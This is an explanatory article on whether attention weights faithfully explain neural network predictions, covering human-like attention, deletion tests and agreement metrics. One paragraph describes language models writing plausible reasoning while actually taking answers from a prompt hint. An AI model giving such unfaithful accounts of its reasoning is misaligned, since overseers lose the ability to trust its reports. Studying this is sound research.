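# Human-like attention as a route to interpretable AI: whether attention explains predictions, and what interpretability costs in performance

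## What attention is, and the argument for making it resemble human attention

In machine learning, attention is a calculation in a neural network that sets how much each part of the input, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of an image, contributes to the network's next step. It gives each part a number, called its attention weight. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so they are easy to draw as shading over a text or a picture. Since at least 2014, researchers have presented such drawings as explanations of what a model did.

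Some researchers want to build models whose attention resembles human attention, meaning the words people would mark as important or the places where their eyes rest. They expect that people will find such models easier to check and have better reason to trust them. That expectation combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

### How attention works

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added attention to a translation network because earlier networks' translations got much worse as sentences got longer. Those networks encoded the whole source sentence as a single fixed-length list of numbers (a vector) and produced the translation from that vector alone. The new network kept a separate vector for every source word and used all of them each time it produced a word of the translation.

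To decide how much to take from each, a small scoring network compares the state of the translation so far with the vector for each source word. It returns a score, which can be any number and is higher for a better match. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

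Here sⱼ is the score of word j and wⱼ is its weight. The network multiplies each word's vector vⱼ by its weight and adds up the results:

c = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The sum c then feeds into the choice of the next word.

If a three-word sentence has scores 2, 0 and 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the vectors were single numbers, say 10, 20 and 30, the weighted sum would be about 15.8. The second word gets 9% despite its score of zero because the weights depend only on the differences between scores (12, 10 and 11 would give the same weights). Since the weights are shares of a total, some word usually gets the largest weight even when no word in the sentence is useful.

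The model learns the scores during training, which adjusts the scoring network along with everything else solely to improve translations. The pictures are a by-product. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised BLEU, a standard score for overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, follows the same steps with a different score. Each position in the text yields three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score between two positions is the dot product of one's query with the other's key (multiply the matching entries and add them up), divided by the square root of the key's length d. The weighted sum runs over the values. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard matrix form:

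Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Transformers run many copies of this calculation in parallel, called heads, and stack them in layers. BERT, a language model often used in this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 sets of weights for each sentence. To present a single attention map, researchers have to select from these sets or average them. For example, in *Aligning Human and Machine Attention for Enhanced Supervised Learning*, Chriqui, Yahav and colleagues (2024) average the 12 heads of a layer and keep only the weights at a special position that stands for the whole sentence.

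Before the model applies attention, the vector at each position already contains information from the rest of the sentence, as Bahdanau and colleagues designed theirs to do. A weight of 0.67 on the first position therefore doesn't reflect attention to the first word alone.

### From weights to explanations

Bahdanau and colleagues drew their weights as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and brighter squares for higher weights. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", the bright squares pair "zone" with "Area" and then run backwards through the English phrase, as a bilingual reader would expect. Bahdanau and colleagues took the grid to show which source words the network had treated as more important.

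*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) did the same for a network that writes captions for photographs. The network divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid and computes 196 weights, one per cell, for each word of the caption. The paper displays the weights by enlarging the grid, blurring it and laying it over the photo, so that the dog is highlighted at the word "dog". It describes this as "an extra layer of interpretability", reports that the highlighted regions matched human intuition very well, and uses the maps to get some sense of why some captions were wrong. Many others also used attention weights to explain neural networks, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) lists several such papers from 2015 to 2018.

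The maps accurately describe one step in a calculation, since the model multiplied those vectors by those weights. It is a further claim that the highlighted words were the reason for the output, and Kadem and Zheng note that early work seldom stated this outright. The claim needs an argument because different weights can produce the same output. In the toy sentence above, weights of 0.42, 0.58 and 0 give the same sum of 15.8, although they put the most weight on the second word and none on the third. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, which makes an exact match much rarer, but later layers can still turn different sums into the same output. In 2019 a dispute began over how far such cases undermine the use of attention as an explanation.

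### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of that dispute depends on the distinction Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw between plausible and faithful explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that led the model to its output. It can be either one without being the other.

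An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a classifier could have a second component that writes a sentence explaining each decision. If developers train this component on explanations written by people, it will learn to produce what a person would have said, but nothing will tie its sentences to what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that setting, a convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome, worse than no explanation.

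*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the reverse case, in an image classifier that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. The researchers used a method that divides the output score among the pixels of the image, and the resulting heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, away from the horse. The corner held a source tag, text naming where the photo came from, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The heatmap was absurd as an account of how to recognise a horse, but it correctly showed what the classifier relied on. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's confidence in "horse" dropped sharply, and when they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. A second model with similar accuracy had a heatmap centred on the horse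 and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to its prediction.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, as does measuring its overlap with a human attention map. Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so every method would fail a strict standard, and the results wouldn't help anyone identify which methods are good enough to use.

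### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

Researchers usually quantify faithfulness by removing words and measuring how the model's confidence changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, defines two such measures. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives its predicted label for the full text x, and let r be the words the explanation highlights.

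comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a classifier rates a film review as positive with a confidence of 0.90. Removing the highlighted words lowers its confidence to 0.45, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45. Keeping only the highlighted words raises its confidence to 0.95, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it suggests that the prediction depended on those words. Despite the name, low sufficiency is also good, because it means that the highlighted words were enough on their own. In this example, the rest of the review slightly lowered the classifier's confidence. Negative comprehensiveness would be a bad sign, because it would mean that confidence rose when the words meant to explain the prediction were removed.

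Attention gives every word some weight, so a tester has to decide how many words to count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either keep as many top-ranked words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. They also score randomly ranked words for comparison. On film reviews, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 for their model, so an attention map that scored 0.06 would have been essentially no better than random.

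These measures can mislead. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent" and either word is enough for a positive prediction, deleting one barely changes the model's confidence, even though the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heatmap explanations and their tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption they decline to endorse. A text with words deleted is also unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone. Deletion scores are best for comparing explanations of the same model on the same data, because these distortions affect all of the explanations to some extent.

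### Three things people call human-like

In this debate, "human-like" refers to where a model attends. Researchers compare the model's attention with a record of what people looked at, clicked on or marked. Chriqui and colleagues give the example of a sentence from a restaurant review, "Will definitely be going back to this place!", in which one annotator marked only "definitely be going back". Annotators, who they say may be tired or biased, make a yes-or-no choice for each word, while the model gives each word a graded share of its attention.

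Machine attention also varies. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes active attention, which a model uses to select image regions as it generates its output, from passive attention, which maps the features that drive the output without affecting the model's processing. Attention weights are active and the horse classifier's heatmap is passive, although papers often call both "attention maps".

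"Human-like" can also describe a network's internal activity. Neuroscientists have compared activity inside object-recognition networks with recordings from the primate visual system, and some benchmarks score the match. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) observe in *EVA* that these networks model how visual features are processed but do not directly model eye movements. A network could therefore do well on such a benchmark without having anything that corresponds to a gaze.

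The reasoning that language models write out before an answer reads like a person thinking aloud, but it can also be plausible without being faithful. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) examines cases in which a model takes the answer from a hint in the prompt while still writing a plausible chain of steps. The test is to remove the hint and see whether the model still gets the correct answer. It isn't obvious how making attention more human-like would help with this problem.

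### The argument in four premises

Advocates tend to make the case for human-like attention in a single sentence. In *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026), a paper on systems that search for evidence, aligning attention with the words people mark is supposed to promote transparency, faithfulness and trustworthiness all at once. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Attention shows what the model used.
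2. People can check a model more easily when it uses the evidence they would use.
3. Such checking makes their trust better founded.
4. The cost in performance is acceptable.

The strongest support for making attention resemble human attention comes from models that are right for the wrong reasons. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and fit what experts know about the problem. They cite a model meant to prioritise pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Patients with asthma did have a lower risk in the hospital's records, because they had received better care from the start. Using the model to decide who needs care would have put those patients in danger.

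*Trained models as scientific specimens* (2026) describes a similar case, in which leading models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays often picked up traces of the particular hospital, such as medical devices in the picture. Researchers call such systems Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people questioning it (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

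Ordinary testing misses these faults whenever the test data contain the same misleading cue as the training data. Ross and colleagues demonstrated this by putting a small grey square in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training set, the square's shade indicated the digit, and their network reached 99.6% accuracy. On test images with random shades, its accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 96% for the same network trained and tested without the squares. Someone who had seen that the network relied on the corner could have predicted the drop.

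People can notice that a classifier relies on the wrong features when they see which parts of an image it used. For an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the researchers showed them the same images with the regions behind each prediction marked, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

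It is a lovely but small result. No comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, and because the classifier was bad by design, the experiment cannot show whether the same pictures would also have put people off a good one. The explanations came from LIME, a method that varies the input and fits a simple model to the changes in output. More awkwardly for advocates of human-like attention, the explanations helped because they did not look human. The students were alerted to the problem when they saw snow where they expected a wolf.

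Ross and colleagues argue for training the mismatch away: if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, then forcing them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour into line as well. *Learning to Look*, which describes image networks as prone to "cheat" on superficial cues, proposes to steer their attention for the same reason. However, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, warn that training can also produce a convincing explanation for a model that still depends on the shortcut. Users are then worse off than before, because they have lost the mismatch that would have alerted them to the problem. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first premise holding after the alignment as well as before it.

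To test the first premise, one can delete the highlighted words and compute the two deletion scores, or change the attention itself and see whether the output changes. Kadem and Zheng favour switching off individual heads. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same tests even to models whose design seems to make them unnecessary, which seems right. DeYoung and colleagues, for example, treat a text model as faithful by construction if one part selects snippets and a separate part receives only those. But the first part processes the whole text, and its choice of snippets can carry information that the snippets themselves do not. Pan and colleagues' EVA classifies an image from a short series of small glimpses, and they describe the path of those glimpses as an auditable record of the evidence the model selected. However, EVA also takes in a view of the periphery with every glimpse, and a list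 of glimpses does not show how the classifier used them.

The second premise is about the evidence a model uses, and a human-looking map does not establish what that evidence is. Dembinsky and colleagues test this directly by planting a shortcut in the training images, then measuring the trained model's accuracy when it is given only the object and when it is given only the shortcut. The difference shows which of the two the model depends on. Testing whether human-like maps also make the model easier to check requires an experiment with people. Participants might try to predict the model's output or catch its errors, both with human-like maps and with equally faithful maps of another kind.

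One objection is that a model can rely on good evidence that people don't look at. *GLIMPSE* (2025) includes a sports image where people look at the players, while the model correctly identifies the sport from the surface and lines of the court. A checker who treats every difference from human attention as a fault would reject sound models along with broken ones.

A test of trust has to compare what people do with how often the model is right. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) compares the share of cases in which participants followed a model with the model's accuracy on those cases. If people follow the model much more often than it is correct, they trust it too much. But even if the two rates match, people could still be following the model in the wrong cases. A good explanation should make them follow it less when it is wrong.

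Success on that test would still not be evidence for the first premise. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust the model when the map highlights punctuation, even though every map would be a false explanation of the prediction.

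Pan and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the tendency of a model's gaze to become less human-like as its accuracy improves. The title of *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), a paper on image transformers, implies that making attention more human-like need not reduce performance. Chriqui and colleagues want to use human attention mainly to improve performance when labelled data are scarce. Testing how human-like attention affects accuracy requires comparing the same model trained with the human signal, without it, and with a shuffled control, in which the same human data are matched to the wrong examples. The control is needed to tell whether a change in accuracy came from what people attended to or merely from adding an extra term to the training. This comparison measures only the effect of human-like attention. Testing the broader claim that interpretable models in general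 are less accurate requires comparing the best interpretable model with the best black box on the same task.

The same change to a model can lower its accuracy on one test set and raise it on another. Another experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* took a classifier of newsgroup posts and removed many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. The classifier's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 88.6% on the original test set but rose from 57.3% to 69.0% on a fresh collection of texts about religion.

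## Measuring how closely a model's attention matches human attention

Researchers measure human agreement by comparing a map of where people attended in a text or image with a map extracted from the model. They have to choose a record of human attention, a way to extract the model's map, and a metric. To put the score in context, careful studies also report how well people match one another and how well a trivial map would have scored. Any of these choices can change the result by more than the difference between two models.

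### Choosing the human record

An eye tracker records where the eyes rest and for how long, and researchers blur these rests, called fixations, into a smooth map. Participants don't have to judge what matters, so the recording includes glances they could not report. It misses what they saw in their peripheral vision and includes many fixations that contributed nothing to their answer.

Where people look also depends on their task. In *HumanVQA* (2026), 20 people answered questions about images while a webcam tracked their gaze. In the paper's examples, gaze spread over the image when people saw it before the question, and concentrated on the relevant part when they had read the question first. A model with diffuse attention maps would look human-like compared with the image-first recordings, but not with the question-first ones.

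Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, used six tasks to map human attention on the same 25 images. Some participants rated how recognisable small patches were, some judged whether a red dot had moved, and some reproduced a dot's position from memory. The other three maps came from existing eye-tracking data on free viewing and two kinds of search. The eye-tracking maps agreed well (correlations of 0.72 to 0.86), but the memory maps correlated only weakly with them (0.14 to 0.17).

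Eye tracking is expensive on a large scale, so Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, had about 800 online workers use a mouse instead. The workers saw a blurred photo with a question about it and sharpened the parts they needed to answer it, which produced a map of where they looked. When they didn't know the answer, they often stopped too soon: someone counting players might uncover two and never find the third. The maps were better when workers were given the answer and asked to sharpen as little as possible. A second group who saw only the sharpened photos got 78.7% of the questions right, compared with 80.0% for the originals. So these maps cover roughly enough of the picture to answer the question, but they leave out the searching a person would normally do.

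For text, annotators usually mark a rationale. Marking is just as deliberate, and an annotator who has marked "superb" may skip "excellent". In medicine, experts outline an abnormality, and researchers have evaluated heatmaps of chest X-rays against such outlines. An outline shows where the finding is but omits everything the expert checked to rule out other diagnoses.

People and models should ideally do the same task when their attention is compared. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers of facial expressions with the gaze of 20 people, who looked at each face for three seconds but were not asked to identify its expression. The people looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while the maps from a convolutional network, a type of image model that builds up features from small neighbouring patches, highlighted the mouth and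 cheeks. Because the people were not doing the network's task, this difference does not show that the network reads expressions differently from people.

### Extracting the model's map

Models don't have a single attention map either. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* reports, for each transformer captioner, whichever of its 32 heads best matched human gaze. The researchers chose the head on some of the images and scored it on the rest, so luck in choosing the head doesn't inflate the score. The score still describes only the best of the 32 heads, not the whole model.

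For networks without attention weights, researchers compute feature importance. Grad-CAM, a popular method, weights the features in a late layer by how strongly the output depends on each. Other methods pass the output score back through the network to the pixels. Stefani and colleagues did this for Mamba, an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and got negative values for evidence against the predicted class. Gaze data cannot be negative, so they set those values to zero and compared only the positive values with gaze.

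The choice of extraction method can change which model looks most human. In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023) tested four image classifiers on 100 photos on which people had marked the important regions. They extracted maps with Grad-CAM and with XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. They measured agreement as the area that both the map and the people highlighted, divided by the area that either highlighted.

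| Model | Type | XRAI | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B6 | convolutional | 0.221 | 0.189 |
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| CaiT | transformer | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| Swin | transformer | 0.079 | 0.264 |

Swin ranks last with XRAI and first with Grad-CAM. Morrison and colleagues describe this as a reversal between convolutional and attention-based models. That is too strong, because CaiT scores poorly with both methods and they found no significant difference between Swin and ResNet-101 under Grad-CAM. Still, researchers who used only one of the two methods would have drawn a very different conclusion about Swin depending on which they chose.

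Langlois and colleagues found the same sensitivity on a larger scale. Across many combinations of network and extraction method, the extraction method explained 35.9% of the variation in agreement with human attention, architecture 25.3%, and training data only 1.5%. AlexNet, an early and fairly simple network, matched human attention best. For text, *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.12 between BERT's raw attention weights and readers' gaze. The correlation was 0.62 for the same model with attention flow, which traces the weights through all the layers.

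### Choosing a metric

Suppose an image has four regions, and people divide their attention among them according to the human map p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). The model's map is q = (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2). Both maps give the first region the most weight, but the model's map gives the second region only 0.1, compared with 0.3 in the human map.

Pearson correlation measures whether the two maps rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both maps have a mean of 0.25, so:

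r = Σ(pᵢ − 0.25)(qᵢ − 0.25) / √[Σ(pᵢ − 0.25)² × Σ(qᵢ − 0.25)²] = 0.03 / √(0.11 × 0.05) = 0.40

Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the regions, and therefore ignores how peaked each map is.

Histogram intersection adds up the attention that the maps have in common:

Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) = 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.70

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model's map predicts the human one. It is zero for identical maps and grows as they differ:

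KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) = 0.1116 + 0.3296 − 0.1099 − 0.0693 = 0.262 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The largest term comes from the second region, where people put 30% of their attention and the model put 10%. If the model had put no attention there, the divergence would have been infinite.

An intersection of 0.70 sounds respectable. But a uniform map, which gives each region 0.25 without regard to the picture, also has an intersection of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.70. Its KL divergence is 0.218, which is better than the model's. (Its correlation doesn't exist, because a flat map neither rises nor falls.)

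Log-likelihood gain builds the baseline into the metric. It treats a map as a forecast of where people will look, takes the logarithm to base 2 of the probability the model gave to each actual fixation, subtracts the same quantity for the baseline, and averages over fixations. The result is in bits per fixation. *DeepGaze IIE* (2021), which presents a model that predicts fixations, treats this as the most principled metric and calls it information gain. With the uniform map as the baseline, the example gives:

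gain = Σ pᵢ log₂(qᵢ / 0.25) = −0.06 bits

Someone betting on the next fixation would do slightly better by spreading the money evenly than by following the model.

The model's map still contains some information about where people look. Averaging it with the uniform map gives (0.325, 0.175, 0.275, 0.225), which has the same correlation of 0.40 and the same intersection of 0.70, but a gain of +0.03 bits. The gain improves because the original map's probabilities were too extreme, which log-likelihood penalises but which doesn't affect the correlation.

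Such conflicts are common in practice. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) examined eight metrics for saliency models, which predict where people will look in an image, and found that they rank the models inconsistently. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) attributes this partly to each metric favouring a different shape of map. When it derived the best map for each metric from a model's predicted probabilities, the rankings agreed much better, though not completely.

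*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) has a recent example with 33 images. Gemini Pro matched human gaze best on three of four metrics, and GPT-4o matched it best on KL divergence. A researcher who chose the metric afterwards could have declared either one the winner. (The GPT-4o maps also came from a list of locations that the model returned as output, so they are not a readout of its internal attention.)

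### Setting a baseline and a ceiling

A uniform map is a weak baseline for images, because people look near the middle of almost any picture. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) therefore compares each saliency model with a centre map, a smooth blob in the middle of the frame that doesn't depend on the image's content. Its metric, AUC, is the share of pairs in which a map ranks a place someone looked at above a comparison place, so 0.5 is chance. The raw version draws the comparison places from anywhere in the image. To keep models from scoring higher just by favouring the centre, a corrected version draws them from where people looked in other images.

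Word frequency provides a trivial baseline for text. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, a map based only on how common each word is reached a correlation of 0.49 with readers' gaze. BERT's 0.62 is only 0.13 above that baseline, and its 0.12 is far below it.

The ceiling on a model's score comes from how well people agree with each other. The simplest way to measure this agreement is to correlate the attention maps of two people and average over all pairs. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* does this for 49 people and gets only 0.25 to 0.27, because a single person's fixations on one image are few and scattered. Its best captioning model scores 0.22 to 0.24, which is 89% of what the paper calls the human upper bound.

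That percentage overstates the match, because both maps in a pair of people contain personal noise, whereas a model's map need not. If each person's map were a shared pattern plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.25 between people would imply that the shared pattern correlates with each person's map at √0.25 = 0.5. The best model reaches a little under half of that ceiling.

A better method builds a map from the fixations of all participants but one, scores it on the fixations of the participant left out, and repeats this for each participant. *DeepGaze II* (2016) then divides the model's gain over the baseline by the gain of this human map. If the human map in the four-region example were a perfect forecast, it would gain 0.31 bits over uniform, so the model's −0.06 bits would be about −20% of the possible gain. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) estimated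 that the saliency models of the time captured only a third of the explainable information.

Even this ceiling depends on how researchers blur the fixations. In *Raising the Ceiling*, Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026) point out that the best saliency models now match or beat the standard human ceilings on several benchmarks, so those ceilings must be too low. Researchers commonly use the same amount of blur everywhere, although datasets often have only about 15 viewers per image. Agrawal and colleagues blur less where fixations cluster and more where they are sparse, and they mix in a centre map, a uniform map and the predictions of a leading saliency model. The median ceiling rose by 5 to 15%, and by more than 25% on the most affected images. Because the new ceiling includes that saliency model's predictions, it will be hard for that model to beat, so it is safest to use for evaluating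 other models.

### Comparing people with models

Das and colleagues used their deblurring maps to test two networks that answer questions about photos. The better network's attention had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, compared with 0.62 between people. A saliency model trained on where people look when they view pictures freely scored 0.50 without seeing the question. A map that simply highlights the centre of the photo scored 0.46, which was also higher than either network.

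To correct for this, Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the centre map. The saliency model then fell to −0.06, while the better network still scored 0.11, which they found promising. But their filter keeps only the cases in which people avoided the centre, so it penalises any map that favours the centre. The corrected AUC instead neutralises people's tendency to look there. The networks had probably learned something about where the question directs people, but not much, given a correlation of only 0.11.

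*Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) tested whether models that perform better also have more human-like attention. A closer match to human gaze was associated with better performance in two older types of network, but not in XLNet, a transformer, which performed best. Architectures seem to differ in how they distribute attention, and human-like attention does not guarantee the best performance.

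A model can also score well without attending to images in a very human way. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* trained four captioning models on identical data. Two produced their captions with a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from word to word, and two with a transformer. The recurrent models matched human gaze better, but their attention maps were diffuse and hardly changed between describing a scene and saying what someone in it was paying attention to. The maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75 for the recurrent models, 0.66 for humans and about 0.35 for the transformers, so the recurrent models adapted to the task less than humans did and the transformers adapted more.

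In the most detailed recent comparison, Stefani and colleagues trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer and a Mamba model on bird species, chest X-rays and facial expressions, without gaze data. The transformer was the most accurate on every dataset, but ResNet's attention correlated most strongly with human gaze. On birds, the correlations were 0.74 for ResNet with Grad-CAM, 0.60 for the transformer and 0.13 for Mamba.

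Those numbers are hard to interpret. Each architecture had its own extraction methods, and on chest X-rays, changing only the method moved ResNet's correlation from 0.15 to 0.35. Stefani and colleagues also did not report a centre map, although photographers tend to put the bird in the middle of the picture. The X-ray gaze came from a single radiologist, so that dataset has no human ceiling.

The X-ray results also depend heavily on the metric. Mamba had the highest Jensen–Shannon similarity of any model, 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical maps, but its correlation with gaze was −0.01. A correlation this close to zero means that the places the map highlights received, on average, no more gaze than the rest of the image. Stefani and colleagues take the two scores to mean that the model finds the right region but distributes its attention within that region differently from the radiologist.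 That can't be quite right, because they computed the correlation over the whole image, and a map that was high in the right region and low elsewhere would correlate positively with gaze.

A nearly flat map could produce both numbers, because Jensen–Shannon similarity tends to give flat maps high scores. In the four-region example, the uniform map scores 0.92 and the model's map scores 0.91. Stefani and colleagues describe Mamba's X-ray maps as highly localised, so flatness may not be the explanation, but a uniform baseline would have helped to settle the question.

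They also report that freezing most of the vision transformer, so that training changed little beyond its final layer, made its attention to X-rays more human-like but lowered its accuracy from 81.3% to 73.8%. Jensen–Shannon similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but the correlation with gaze fell from 0.16 to −0.04. On birds and faces, freezing lowered both measures of agreement. This is weak evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and human-like attention, since agreement rose on only one dataset and by only one of the two measures.

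### Why agreement doesn't establish faithfulness

All of these metrics measure only plausibility, so a map can score well whatever its source. In Das and colleagues' study, showing the saliency model's map beside each answer instead of the network's own attention would have raised agreement with human attention from 0.26 to 0.50, even though the saliency map had no connection with how the network reached its answer.

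A low score is just as ambiguous. The model may rely on evidence that people ignore, or the extraction method may produce a poor map of a model that relies on sensible evidence. BERT's score rises from 0.12 with raw attention weights to 0.62 with attention flow, even though the model's computation is the same in both cases.

Langlois and colleagues went beyond correlation by hiding parts of images. People recognised objects more easily when the visible parts came from a network's attention map than when they came from control masks, and masking images with human maps also affected the networks' performance. This is good evidence that people and networks can use the same regions, but it doesn't establish that a network relied on those regions when it had the whole image.

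A map that agrees less with human attention can be more faithful to the model. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* also includes an input-reduction test, which gives a model only some of the words in a text, chosen by a map's ranking, and measures how well it still performs. Models performed better with words chosen by the less human-like maps.

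## Testing attention weights in recurrent text classifiers

The dispute over attention as explanation began in 2019 with recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a running summary as they go. Transformers have since replaced them in most language work, and the results from recurrent networks do not automatically apply to current models. Researchers still use the same tests, though, and still raise the same objections to them.

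Most of the experiments used a bidirectional version (BiLSTM) of the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common kind of recurrent network. One LSTM processes the text forwards and another backwards, and their outputs for each word are combined into one vector. A single attention layer computes a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. Unlike BERT, such a classifier has only one set of attention weights for each text, so there is no need to choose which set to display.

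In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing the weights should change the predictions. They tested both expectations on text classification (film reviews, news, tweets and hospital records), question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

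### Comparing attention with feature importance

Jain and Wallace measured each word's importance in two ways. They computed the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, while holding the attention weights at the values the model had computed. They also ran a leave-one-out test, in which they deleted the word and recorded how much the output changed.

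They then ranked the words of each text by attention and by importance, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four words make six pairs. If the two rankings put four pairs in the same order and two in the opposite order, τ is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure, with a range where the classes differ.

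| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

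For the BiLSTM on IMDB, attention and gradients ranked a little over two-thirds of the pairs in the same order. On 20 Newsgroups, the order matched for about 55% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The averaging model in the last column has the same kind of attention layer, but it processes each word separately beforehand, so no vector contains information about neighbouring words. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is why its attention agrees so much better with the gradients. In a BiLSTM, the vector for "time" in "what a waste of time" can also carry information about "waste". If the model puts its attention weight on that vector, a heatmap highlights "time", but the gradient, which traces the output back through the recurrent connections to the input, can be large for "waste". This mixing of information across words would also explain why Mohankumar and colleagues (2020,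 cited in Bibal and colleagues' survey) found that LSTMs put significant attention on punctuation in several datasets.

The averaging model's correlation of 0.65 is weaker evidence for attention as a measure of importance than it looks. In that model, the gradient for a word is the word's attention weight multiplied by how strongly the rest of the model responds to the word. Because the weight is a factor in the gradient it is compared with, a fairly high correlation is almost inevitable.

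Kendall's τ can be noisy, because a long review has dozens of words like "the" and "of" whose order hardly matters but counts as much as the order of the important words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but reply that noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much. Yet those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. The main exception was SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

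Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, raised a more serious objection: importance measures often disagree with one another, so anyone who rejects attention for disagreeing with them would have to reject those measures too. They compared five newer methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. One was LIME, the method behind the wolf and husky experiment. The others were Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two variants of a method called SHAP, one based on Integrated Gradients and the other on DeepLIFT. On DistilBERT, the methods' average agreement with one another was only 0.11, excluding these closely related pairs, while attention's average agreement with them was 0.17.

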